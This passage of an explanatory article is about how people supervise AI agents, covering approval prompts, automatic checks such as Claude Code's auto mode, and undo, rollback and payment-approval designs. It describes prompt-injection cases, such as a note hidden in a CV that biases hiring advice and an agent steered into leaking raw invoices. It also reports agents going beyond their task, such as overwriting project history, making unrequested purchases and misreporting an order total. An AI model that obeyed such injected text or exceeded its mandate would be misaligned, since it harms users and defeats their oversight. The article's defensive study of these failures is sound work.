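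People might be more careful with their own projects, but the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published these results to support a product decision, so an independent replication would be useful. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in real work, they would still miss nearly 60 per cent.

Keeping the human prompt as a backup to the automatic check would have achieved very little in this test. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6 per cent instead of 89.0.

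### Automatic approval in place of the click

Auto mode gives the approval decision to a second model. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. As with Chrome's critic, this keeps hidden instructions away from the model that decides. It also keeps the agent's explanations from influencing the decision.

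The check has two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons more carefully about those actions. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the full check blocked 0.4 per cent. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. The manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

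Fewer false alarms meant more misses. The full check missed 17 per cent of Anthropic's 52 real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

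The miss rate also depends on which actions are tested. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which the second model does not check. By contrast, the commands in the test with 1,053 people were clearly dangerous, which presumably made them easier for an automatic check to catch.

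Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test its latest models against prompt injection, and none of 720 attacks succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

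In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier article, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. The argument for auto mode is that few people seem to do so.

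### Approving less and interrupting more

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, going from 5 per cent of turns at around ten sessions to about 9 per cent. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

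Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions may also have risen partly because users who have switched off the prompts have no other way to object. Users interrupted most often to supply technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users are evidently still paying attention, but these figures don't show how many harmful actions they stop.

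Interrupting an agent also works better for programming than for shopping or messaging, because a developer who notices a bad edit can usually restore the earlier version of the file. A user may not see an order or a message until it has been placed or sent.

### Supervising an assistant for a day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who work outside the software industry each supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The actions came up in everyday tasks involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying an unrequested lounge pass.

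One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven extras, to the group for approval. The third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the extra actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the required ones. These results are far better than the programmers', though there were only 18 prompts, written in plain language. With the standing rules, the share of extra actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32). The table shows how often people approved each extra action when prompted.

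| Action beyond the assigned task | Group that decided on every action | Group with standing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
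| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Some of these approvals may have been good decisions. A user who reads an offer of $12 insurance and decides they want it has authorised the purchase, even though they never asked for it. Yan measured whether people kept the assistant to its task, not whether they agreed to what it did. But some approvals are hard to explain that way. In 56 cases, participants in the rules group saw a prompt for an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them.

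The rules failed mainly because people used them to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at the time. It is unclear why they approved so readily. Having written rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan's design can't test that because these prompts appeared only where someone had chosen "ask". Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling didn't indicate how well they were protected.

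The study's weaknesses are that nothing real was at stake and that Yan assigned later recruits only to the standing-rules group, although the result was similar among participants recruited earlier.

### What the prompt shows

A prompt that lists the exact inputs of a call can still hide what the user needs to know. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file named "report.csv". The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The file name looks normal and the recipient is correct, but the user has forbidden this disclosure.

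Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
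| The inputs, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Stating the combined effect, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, seems to have helped further and saved about five seconds compared with the log. But with 20 people per version, the further improvement is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the combined effect made no difference when harm depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

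Even with the best screen, people in the study approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of the requests they saw were harmful. Such requests are much rarer in ordinary use, so people would probably be less alert. The statements in the study were also always correct. An agent's client might produce a confident but wrong statement, which could persuade users to approve something they would otherwise have questioned.

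### When the agent itself is misleading

Many people who supervise an agent don't suspect it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a CV biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Although 75.3 per cent of participants felt confident they could recognise the risks of AI, only 8.6 per cent noticed anything wrong, and 2.7 per cent correctly identified the attack. Technical experts were often more susceptible, apparently because they paid more attention to how the agent worked than to what it told them.

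Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because people took a warning as a sign of openness. The effective warnings interrupted the task and made the claim in question easy to check.

Supervision can still help people avoid manipulative page designs. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. This was largely because they ended the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, so the agent often failed to finish. They also tended to look only where the agent was working and missed the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

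People may also learn little from watching an agent fail. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), participants were as willing to delegate tasks after watching agents under six kinds of attack as they were before, possibly because they never noticed the attacks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that participants could describe lapses in their oversight afterwards but often didn't recognise them at the time. Asking users whether they read their prompts is therefore unlikely to show how well they supervise.

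### What browser and phone warnings add

Researchers studied careless approval for years before AI agents existed. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of a privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. They seemed to respond to its familiar appearance and pay little attention to the text.

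Android phones used to display a list of permissions before each app was installed. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups 17 per cent paid attention to the list, and only 3 per cent of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Wijesekera and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, recorded how apps used their permissions on 36 people's phones and asked the owners about specific occasions. Participants said they would have liked to block over a third of the requests, although installing the apps had counted as agreeing to all of them.

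Yet some warnings work well. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They ignored a third of Firefox's warnings about possibly insecure connections, but 70.2 per cent of Chrome's. Because the two browsers' warnings covered similar problems, these differences are good evidence that design matters, although the browsers' users may also have differed.

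Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning to make the safe choice visually prominent. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that nearly 30 per cent more users then chose to stay safe, but that the team failed to make the warning easy to understand. People followed the advice without understanding the reason for it, which is acceptable for a malware warning because turning back is nearly always right. This approach is harder to copy for an agent. Users want most of the actions an agent proposes, so a prompt that steered them towards "refuse" would mostly block actions they wanted, such as purchases.

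Malware warnings are also rare, and people quickly pay less attention to warnings that repeat. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and continued to fall after that. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues followed people over a five-day working week. Attention declined during the week but partly recovered overnight, so a break from prompts seems to restore some of their effect.

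### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One remedy is to vary a warning's appearance, such as its colours or layout. In the scanner studies, attention declined much more slowly when the design changed. Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with permission warnings on people's own phones, and users who saw varying designs continued to heed them far more than those who saw the standard one. This evidence comes from older warnings. But for agents on the web, users will find it harder to recognise a genuine browser prompt if it looks different every time.

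Another approach is to make people engage with the important detail before they can continue. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) first accustomed people to a dialog, then put critical information in a field that had been useless until then. Designs that briefly blocked people from continuing and drew their attention to the field made them two to three times as likely to decide on the basis of that information. An agent's client could similarly ask the user to type an order's total before paying. Li and colleagues' finding that effective warnings interrupt people is consistent with this approach, but it isn't a test of this design.

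Showing fewer prompts is the most popular remedy, but the evidence from agents is mixed. In Anthropic's test, people caught more in the first few prompts than after 50. In Yan's study, a model filtered the prompts for one group, which saw ten instead of 18. That group blocked 53.9 per cent of the extras, no better than the group that saw every prompt. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. If so, removing prompts prevents attention from declining later but doesn't make people more attentive at the start.

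A client can also reuse an earlier approval for similar actions, within limits on the tool and its inputs. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people compared such a scheme with a baseline. Their ratings measure how they experienced the scheme, and in Yan's study people's experience was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans in Claude Code, which shows that they engage with them, but nobody planted a harmful step in those plans to see whether users would find it. Users also approve a plan before the agent knows the final price or seller.

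Some participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* wanted to be involved earlier. Operator, the agent they supervised, chose a product on its own and then asked before placing the order. One participant wondered why it had picked that product, and another wanted to see the top three options, choose one, and then confirm. Someone who has just compared three products is likely to notice if the confirmation shows a fourth, which makes the final click better evidence of agreement. However, this idea comes from interviews and still needs a test of how many wrong orders people would catch.

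## When to ask, and how to make mistakes recoverable

Each confirmation request uses some of the user's attention, so a client has to decide which actions are worth confirming. If it also makes mistakes easier to correct, it needs to ask less often.

### A rule for when to ask

A client deciding whether to rely on a read-only hint compares the expected loss, p × L, with the burden of a prompt, c. Users miss some of the mistakes they are asked about, but this comparison assumes they catch them all. For actions in general, let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, L the loss if it happens anyway, and d the chance that the user catches an unwanted action when asked.

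If the client asks, the user pays c in time and annoyance, and an unwanted action still gets through with probability 1 − d, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L instead of p × L. Asking is therefore the cheaper option when

p × L × d > c.

The left side is the average loss that a prompt prevents. These invented figures show how the rule separates two shopping actions:

| | Placing a $240 order | Adding an item to a basket |
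|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is unwanted (p) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Loss if unwanted (L) | $240 | $0.50 |
| Chance that the user catches it (d) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss prevented per prompt | $2.88 | 1.5 cents |
| Cost of asking (c) | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Worth asking? | Yes | No |

The agent makes more mistakes with the basket in this example, but the user can remove a wrong item in seconds. With the order's values of p and d, a prompt is worth showing for any order above $16.67.

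This approach comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. It describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value. This produced two probability thresholds. LookOut acted above the higher one, did nothing below the lower one, and asked in between.

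The simple rule omits the option of doing nothing, which matters for agents. Suppose a wanted $240 order is worth $20 to the user, and let g be the chance that they want it. If the user approves 40 per cent of unwanted orders when asked, they lose an average of $96 for each unwanted order the agent asks about. Asking is therefore worth 20g − 0.20 − 96(1 − g) dollars, which is positive only if g is above about 83 per cent. Below that level, the agent shouldn't propose the order, because the user might approve it carelessly. Above about 99.9 per cent, it can order without asking.

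An unsure agent can still do something useful, such as leaving the goods in the basket. Horvitz similarly recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly, to avoid laborious undoing later. He also pointed out that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, so a client doesn't need to calculate anything at each click. "Ask about every order over $20" is one such threshold.

### How needless prompts weaken the others

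The value of d falls as prompts multiply, as it did in Anthropic's test with planted commands.

Suppose that in one week an agent places two $240 orders and adds 40 items to baskets. d is 0.6 if the client asks only about the orders, but falls to 0.2 if it asks about all 42 actions. These figures are also invented.

| | Ask about the 2 orders | Ask about all 42 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented on orders | $5.76 | $1.92 |
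| Loss prevented on basket items | $0 | $0.20 |
| Cost of asking | $0.40 | $8.40 |
| Net benefit | $5.36 | −$6.28 |

Even if clicking cost the user nothing, asking about everything would prevent only $2.12 of losses instead of $5.76. Each basket prompt lowers d by 0.01 on average, so the user loses nearly ten cents to bad orders they no longer catch, in addition to the 20 cents the prompt itself costs.

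In a talk at Cambridge, *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, Böhme (2011) described needless prompts as a negative externality, meaning a harm that falls on someone other than whoever causes it. A shop that triggers them uses up the user's attention, but the harm falls on the user later, perhaps at a different shop.

Two modelling studies support asking for approval selectively, though neither measured fatigue in real users. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a simulated reviewer gets tired, and the safest policy does not send the reviewer every action it could. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that the ranking of policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

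It is difficult to decide which actions warrant asking the user. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied several policies to recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and counted how often each would have asked the user. The recordings included 1,209 harmless runs and 29 successful attacks traceable to a particular action.

| When the client asks | Prompts in harmless runs | Attack actions paused |
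|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| As above, and before sending data out once the session has read any | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Asking only about severe actions removed over 40 per cent of the prompts but missed most of the attacks. The last policy paused 11 more attacks with only nine more prompts, but all 11 depend on treating the opening of a web page as a possible way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated it as ordinary reading, the policy paused only 18 attacks. Nobody answered these prompts either, so the table shows when a user would have had a chance to object, not how many attacks users would have stopped.

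### Where to ask in a long task

Horvitz's method handles one decision at a time, but an agent may take dozens of steps before it reaches a checkout. Zhou, Roy and colleagues extended the method to whole tasks in *When Should Users Check?* (2025). They watched eight people supervise agents. When the result was wrong, participants usually went through the steps in order to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. A check partway through leaves fewer steps to search and redo, but the check itself takes time. Zhou and colleagues' program works backwards from the end of a task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time.

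One study tested scheduled checks with 48 people and simulated agents. In one task, an agent filled a shopping cart in eight steps and got each step right 87.5 per cent of the time, so it got all eight right only about 34 per cent of the time. Across three kinds of task, scheduled checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. They saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early, but took 4.5 per cent longer when it came late. The timed comparisons all contained an error, so the checks would save less time with a more reliable agent.

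This schedule minimises only time, so it can help decide when the user should look at a half-filled cart, but not whether to ask before paying. The harm from a wrong payment goes beyond the time it takes to repeat a step. The study also gives a reason not to let users guess p. Many participants thought filling a cart was trivial and expected few checks there, although agents often got it wrong.

### What the rule leaves out

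The probability that an action is unwanted, p, is rarely known. For the $240 order, a prompt is worthwhile unless p is below one in 720. If a client has seen n orders without an unwanted one, a statistical rule of thumb puts p below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The client would therefore need about 2,160 orders without an unwanted one before it could stop asking, and it might have to start counting again whenever the model or the shop's page changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from benchmarks and updating it after each success or failure. This is practical for frequent actions such as adding things to carts, but less so for rare ones such as closing an account.

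The rule also depends on whose losses L includes. If an agent sends a friend's medical letter to the wrong person, the user may lose little and the friend a great deal. The client could include the friend's loss in L and ask more often, but only the user sees the prompt, and they may not consider the friend's interests when they read it.

Average loss is also a poor guide when a mistake could be disastrous. Suppose there is a one in 200,000 chance that an agent will transfer a user's life savings of $50,000 to a stranger. With d at 0.6, a prompt prevents an average loss of 15 cents, which is less than the 20 cents it costs, so the client wouldn't ask. Most people would click once to protect their savings, because losing everything is far worse than making about 200 mistakes of $240 each. A client can deal with this by always asking when the possible loss is above a set amount, however small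 p is. Zhou and colleagues propose exploring such mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

When there is an adversary, p depends on the rule. If a client doesn't ask about orders below $16.67, a fraudulent shop can charge $16 fifteen times and collect $240 without triggering a prompt. An attacker can also wear the user down with harmless requests before making the harmful one. *Approve What, Exactly?* considers a limit on how often an agent can ask, a cap of one pending request at a time, and a lockout after refusals. These measures reduce the number of attempts, but each remaining attempt could still get past the user.

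### Making mistakes cheaper

The client can often do more by lowering L than by improving the prompt.

Staging means the agent prepares an action without carrying it out, for example by drafting an email or filling in a checkout form. If the user reads a bad draft before sending it, the only loss is the time it takes to delete it.

With delayed execution, the client accepts the action but waits before carrying it out. Email services with an "undo send" button hold each message for a few seconds so the user can cancel it. An agent's client could similarly hold a routine email for ten minutes and notify the user. A delay wouldn't suit buying tickets to a concert that is about to sell out, and it doesn't help a user who sees the notice too late.

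A cancellation window lets the user reverse an action after it has taken effect. Suppose users notice 80 per cent of unwanted orders in time and cancel them at no cost. The average loss from an unwanted $240 order falls to $48, and a prompt prevents an average loss of only 58 cents instead of $2.88. The client should still ask about this order, but the price above which a prompt is worthwhile rises from $16.67 to about $83. This calculation depends on users noticing the order, and the notification should come from something other than the model, since Operator reported the wrong total for Fowler's eggs.

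A spending cap limits the total loss even if nobody notices a problem. With a cap of $50 a week, the fraudulent shop's $16 charges would stop after the third. A cap also replaces some prompts, since the user has approved small purchases in advance. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that an agent either ask or use a pre-approved budget for actions whose effects it can remedy at a known cost.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do by mistake or under an attacker's control. An agent that can read email but not send it can't send a message to the wrong person. If its access to a shop expires after an hour, an attacker who plants an instruction the next day can't use that access. But someone has to predict what the task needs, and if the permissions are too narrow, the agent has to ask more often.

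Backups let the user restore files or records after a bad change. If there is no earlier version to restore, the agent may be able to offset the first action with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking or returning a parcel. Database researchers developed this idea in 1987 for long series of operations, which they called sagas. If a step fails, the system runs a compensating action for each completed step, in reverse order.

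Agents should generally leave the step that is hardest to reverse until last. In Trofimov and Novikov's travel example, the agent ended up with a non-refundable flight. If it had reserved the refundable hotel first and then checked the combined price, it could have cancelled the hotel without losing anything.

### An undo in GoEX

Some researchers have tried to make undoing a standard part of how agents run. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge a proposed command. Their system lets the agent act first and the user check afterwards. If the agent sends a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, an undo works as follows:

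1. GoEX takes the user's Slack credential from a store on the user's device and leaves the others, such as the bank's, where they are.
2. The model writes the command that sends the message, and GoEX runs it in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer.
3. If the user wants to undo the action, GoEX looks for a matching reverse command in a table. If there is none, the model writes one.
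4. GoEX runs the reverse command, which deletes the message, and records whether it worked.

Patil and colleagues write that, because of this record, the model can be "wrong at most once". That one mistake could still matter, for example if the reverse command deletes more messages than the agent sent. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions with a known reverse.

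GoEX has stronger options for data that the user controls. It can leave a database change uncommitted until the user accepts it or rolls it back, although this slows the system down. For files, it can use Git, which keeps earlier versions. It can't undo a sent email, so it limits the damage by restricting which services the agent can reach. It does this crudely, choosing credentials by searching the user's request for the name of a service. The paper presents a design and doesn't measure how often an undo succeeds.

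Later systems went further. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if something fails, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of everything the system has done. Such features are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

### Holding effects back in Cordon

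*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays most effects until the task is ready. In one example, an agent runs a cleanup command that stays inside a folder it is allowed to change but would delete far too many files there.

1. Cordon runs the command on a separate copy of the files. The agent sees them disappear, but the real folder doesn't change.
2. If the agent also tries to send a message, Cordon places it in an outbox.
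3. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks all the changes and waiting messages together. Here it finds more deletions than its policy allows.
4. Cordon discards the copy and cancels the messages. Had the check succeeded, it would have updated the real folder and sent them.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. For example, an agent may read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log, and post the summary to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the summary may expose the key.

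Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of violation Cordon checks for, so Cordon would probably do worse on problems they hadn't anticipated. On two standard sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

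The rollback test is more informative about undoing. It used five failed tasks, for a total of 15 trials.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median number of leftover changes | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. A cleanup step removed them in most cases but didn't restore changed file permissions. The differences in speed hardly matter to a user, but the leftover changes do, because a folder can look restored when it isn't.

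Cordon can reverse only actions that pass through it, and only before it releases them. An order to a web shop could wait in the outbox, but once Cordon sends it, Cordon can only record what happened and help with compensation. An agent that needs the shop's reply to continue would presumably have to send the order early, which would remove much of the benefit of holding it.

Rolling back an agent's memory can cause harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. If a client restores an agent to a point before it ordered some shoes, the order still exists, but the agent has no record of it and may buy a second pair. A lost reply can also lead an agent to repeat an action. *UndoBench* (2026), which mainly tested two small open-weight models, found serious problems with duplicate actions when the confirmation of a completed action didn't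 arrive. Cordon gives each waiting action a unique key and doesn't resend an action that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### What an undo cannot restore

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the user or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

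A refund fails the second condition because the shop has to cooperate. The user may also have to pay return postage, wait a week for the money, or have no gift to give on the birthday. Waghmare and Sufi class an action as compensable only if a further action leads to an outcome the user accepts at a limited and known cost, so a nominal right to a refund isn't enough to qualify.

A sent message fails the third condition as soon as somebody reads it. Neither deleting it from the chat nor backing up the sender's mailbox can undo what the reader has learned. L therefore stays high for disclosures even when the service has a delete button.

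Restoring the earlier state can also destroy good work done since. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent change a file, let someone else edit another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the changes kept the edit, but it left the file alone when both changes affected the same line, so a person would have to decide. For a family calendar or a shared document, a safe undo has to remove the agent's mistake and keep what others have done since.

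The same action may be reversible in one setting and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored plain text but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a more elaborate editor. A site that labels "close tab" as reversible would therefore be right for only some of its users.

So a site's promise of reversibility is another form of self-declared intent, like a read-only hint. "Free cancellation within 24 hours" may be true, but the client can't test it before ordering. Buyers sometimes have a legal right to cancel, but using it takes time and requires finding the seller. A client should therefore lower its estimate of L mainly for protections the site doesn't control, such as a delay the client adds before sending, a spending limit on the card, or a backup on the user's side.

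## Payments, proof of approval and liability

A client can hold the finalizeCart call until the user approves a total of 84.50 euros, but it can't stop the shop's server from charging 94.50 afterwards. The user's bank or card company can, because the money has to pass through it. Payment systems can therefore tie an approval to one amount and one payee, and have someone other than the shop check that the charge matches. This check doesn't depend on the name, description or hints the shop wrote for its tool.

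### Dynamic linking

EU law requires banks to use "strong customer authentication" for most online payments. The payer has to prove their identity in two independent ways, for example with their phone and a fingerprint. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) also requires "dynamic linking", which is detailed in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389. The payer has to see the amount and the payee, and the resulting authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee.

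Suppose a user only wants to review their cart, but the agent calls finalizeCart and the shop tries to charge the card. The bank's app then asks the user to approve a payment of 84.50 euros to the shop, and the user can refuse. The prompt appears even if the shop labelled the tool as read-only. If the user approves, the shop can't use that approval to collect 94.50 euros.

However, many payments are exempt. A bank may skip authentication for a limited number of consecutive payments of up to 30 euros, and for payments to shops on the payer's list of trusted payees. It may also skip authentication for larger payments that a fraud analysis rates as low-risk, and 84.50 euros is small enough to qualify. A charge to a saved card could therefore go through without any prompt. US law has no equivalent authentication rule, and Fowler learned about the egg purchase from an alert afterwards.

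Dynamic linking also doesn't cover what the user is buying. The bank receives the same amount and payee whether the cart holds one pair of shoes or a cheaper pair and a gift card.

### Secure Payment Confirmation

In an ordinary online checkout, the shop's page displays the price, and the bank has to trust that it displayed the right one. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard known as SPC, has the browser display the price instead. A purchase works as follows:

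1. The user registers a credential with their bank, usually during an earlier purchase. The credential includes a secret key that can sign data.
2. At checkout, the shop asks the bank for the credential's identifier and a random number that the bank will accept only for this payment.
3. The shop passes these to the browser with the payee and the total.
4. The browser shows the payment details in its own interface, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check.
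5. The credential signs the details that the browser displayed, and the shop forwards the signed result to the bank.
6. The bank compares the signed details with the payment that the shop has requested.

In the draft's example, a merchant tells the bank it is charging $100 but passes $1 to the browser. The user approves $1, so the signed amount doesn't match the request and the bank can refuse the payment. The merchant's code can't change the signed details.

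SPC also makes it harder for an agent to approve its own purchase, because an agent that can click every button on a page still can't supply the user's fingerprint. The draft includes a testing mode in which the browser acts as if the user had seen and accepted the details, and software that controls a browser could try to turn it on. But signing still requires the fingerprint or an equivalent, so the testing mode alone shouldn't produce a valid approval.

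The design works best when the agent runs in the user's own browser, because it needs a visible page and a credential on the device. An agent that runs a hidden browser on a remote server can't easily use it. The signature covers the total but not the list of items.

According to W3C's *Call for Implementations*, Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) makes the authentication that PSD2 requires less burdensome and produces cryptographic evidence of the user's consent. Chrome implements SPC, but the 2 July 2026 version of the specification is still a draft, and it can't advance until two independent implementations work together.

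### Buying shoes through AP2 with the user present

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) extends the signed approval to the contents of the cart and covers purchases made while the user is away. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords. In *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google gives keeping the protocol independent of any one platform as a reason.

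The current version of AP2, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the shop checks it. The Payment Mandate covers how the user pays, and the companies that handle the money check it. A hash of the shop's checkout links the two mandates, so neither works with a different order.

Besides the agent and the shop, a purchase involves a credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card, and a payment processor, which collects the money for the shop. It also needs a "trusted surface", the screen where the user gives approval. Ordinary code has to run this screen, because a language model could misstate what the user is approving.

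AP2's *Flow Examples* describes each step. For the shoes, it would go like this:

1. The agent fills the cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the items and the total of 84.50 euros.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user, asks for a fingerprint or similar check, and signs both.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card.
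5. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the current cart, and requests payment with the token.
6. The payment processor checks that the token is valid for this checkout. The processor and the shop then return signed receipts.

If the agent changes the total to 94.50 after step 3, the signature no longer matches and the credential provider refuses to issue a token. If the shop asks for 94.50, the processor should find that the user's approval covers only 84.50. Because the shop signs the checkout first, it can't plausibly claim later that it offered a different price.

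How strongly a signature proves the user's approval depends on who holds the signing key. In one version of AP2, the user signs with their own key, while in the other, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf and everyone else relies on its statement that the user approved. That may be enough for a shop that trusts the company, but it is weaker evidence if the user and the company later disagree about whether the user approved anything.

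### Limits for purchases while the user is away

A user who wants a pair of shoes only if the price drops below 90 euros can't approve the final checkout in advance, so in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) they sign "open" mandates that contain limits. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that specific purchase and presents both sets. Each open mandate specifies the agent's key, so another program that copies the mandate can't use it.

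AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which the open Checkout Mandate allows the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, in women's size 9, from a single shop. The mandate is valid for one hour. Nineteen seconds after the open mandate is created, the agent signs a closed mandate for a $199 checkout with standard shipping and 30-day returns.

The limits can also include choices. In another example, the user allows either red or blue shoes, plus one pair of socks. A cart with the blue shoes and the socks passes, but a cart with both pairs of shoes or no socks fails.

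| Limit | Which open mandate contains it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Items and quantities | Checkout Mandate | The shop |
| Permitted shops | Checkout Mandate | The shop |
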